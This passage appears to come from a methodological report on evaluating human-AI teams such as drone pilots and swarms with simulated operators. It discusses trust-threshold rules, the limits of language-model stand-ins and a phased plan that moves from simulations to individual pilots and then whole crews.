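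Supporters of simulated users don't usually claim that simulation can replace people entirely. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), which compares simulated shoppers with participants in a real user study, cites work in which simulated users detected improvements between versions of an interface. Telling which version is better requires only relative validity. Zhou and colleagues also defend simulation for fast, repeatable experiments. They recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. If the agents rank the same in both, testers have some reason to rely on the larger set of simulated results.

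Language models are too cooperative, which is a particular concern in tests of drones and robots. The soldiers in the SESU simulation kept interrupting their robots, whereas a language model in the same role might give one complete order and wait. The swarm would then seem to work much more smoothly than it would with real soldiers. Before using the language model for anything else, testers could check for this by comparing how often it interrupts the robots with how often real soldiers do.

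### Trust as a rule in the program

In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) simulated people and AI working together to get a ground vehicle through a minefield. A drone films the road ahead, a simulated human or an AI classifies it as clear or not, and the vehicle takes the chosen road. The AI is faster, but its accuracy varies more with the terrain. The researchers compared many ways of dividing the work, such as having the human approve the AI's classifications or letting the AI override the human's.

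In one arrangement, the simulated human reclassifies a road when the AI's confidence is below a threshold. The threshold falls each time the AI is right, to represent growing trust, and rises by 20 per cent after the vehicle hits a mine, to represent betrayal. If the threshold starts at 80 per cent and falls by one percentage point for each correct decision, it reaches 70 per cent after ten correct decisions, and a mine strike then raises it to 84. Measuring this "trust" in the simulation would only reproduce the testers' own rule, because anyone can calculate it from the list of the AI's successes and failures.

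In another arrangement, the human does the classifying but can pass the job to the AI. This simulated human's "paranoia" rises with each consecutive road classified as clear. After ten clear roads, it is more nervous, while the one in the earlier arrangement is more relaxed. Either could describe a real soldier, and running the simulation more times would not show which is more accurate.

The simulation is still useful for working out the consequences of a rule. If soldiers did lose trust this sharply after hitting a mine, testers could learn how much longer the journey would take and whether the extra checks would prevent another strike. Singh and Szajnfarber found that the division of work, the surroundings and the combination of the two all had statistically significant effects, although almost any difference becomes significant with enough simulated runs. More interestingly, a larger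 map with the same density of mines greatly changed the relative performance of some arrangements, so testers who had tried only the small map might have chosen the wrong arrangement.

A learned policy or a language model avoids an explicit trust rule, but it doesn't solve the problem. A network trained on recordings of pilots may copy how often they relied on the drone, including any effect of trust, but it cannot show how they would react to a new drone that fails in a different way. A language model can fill in a trust questionnaire, but its answers may not resemble a person's. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people and GPT-5.1 read the same customer-service conversations, and GPT-5.1's answers indicated considerably more willingness to use the agent again.

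A scripted operator also risks nothing when it relies on a drone, so its threshold is just a model of trust. The operator's reliance is evidence about real pilots only if the tester has shown that it behaves as they do.

Researchers can use simulated operators to test a theory of trust if they have data from people. They could fit a rule for how trust changes to the takeovers of 20 pilots, then use it to predict when ten others will take over as the drone succeeds and fails. They should compare its predictions with those of a simpler rule that assumes each pilot's trust never changes. If the first rule did no better, its extra detail would be unnecessary for predicting takeovers. If it predicted the new pilots' takeovers well, testers could use it with more confidence for similar pilots and drones, although the evidence about trust would still have come from the real pilots.

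### Simulated operators first, then people

Steinfeld and colleagues suggest that a simplified model of a person is acceptable when no precise model is available and tests with people would be risky or impractical. Their example is a robot hand that has to shake hands thousands of times with people whose hands differ in size, shape and movement. A rough model of human hands can show whether the grip is reliable without risking anyone's fingers. They also support using simplified models early in development, before experiments with people.

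The choice depends on what the testers want to find out. For a team of drones and their pilots, it might look like this:

| Question | Suitable operator |
|---|---|
| Does the software cope with late, repeated or contradictory orders? | Simulated, with fixed rules |
| With how many drones does a queue start to build up? | Simulated, with task times measured from people |
| Which combinations of weather and link delay cause trouble? | Simulated, over thousands of runs |
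| Do pilots understand the display? | Individual pilots |
| Do pilots notice errors and rely on the drone when they should? | Individual pilots |
| Does the crew pass on information in time? | Whole crews |

*Virtual Reality Framework for Multi-human Multi-agent Adaptive Teamwork* (Salisbury, Bobb and colleagues, 2022) proposes three phases that move from simulated operators to real people. In the first, synthetic agents approximate human behaviour and help with the AI's initial training. In the second, individual operators try the system in a simulated mission. In the third, people in networked virtual-reality headsets work on tasks as a team. The researchers demonstrated the approach in a virtual combat simulation with a rifle-mounted aiming system and small drones, and used feedback from users to decide what a future decision aid should do.

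This order saves expensive human time. Simulated pilots might test 200 combinations of fog, delay and drone errors and find ten that cause trouble, and real pilots can then spend their 40 hours on those ten. Crews come last because each run requires several people at once, so basic problems such as an unreadable display should be found before then.

Testers should also use the results of each phase to revise the earlier ones. If real pilots take 12 seconds to choose a route instead of the 10 in the task-time model, the analyst can correct the figure and repeat the simulated runs. In the corrected model, the queue may start to build up with fewer drones than expected. Testers should then check the new prediction with different pilots, because a model will fit the data used to correct it.

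The main danger in starting with simulated operators is that testers may reject a good design before any person has tried it. Carroll and colleagues' cloned players could not learn to work around an agent's habits, but people could. A drone that does badly with a fixed simulated pilot might do well with a real one after half an hour's practice. Testers can guard against this by having real pilots try a few designs that did badly in simulation as well as those that did well.
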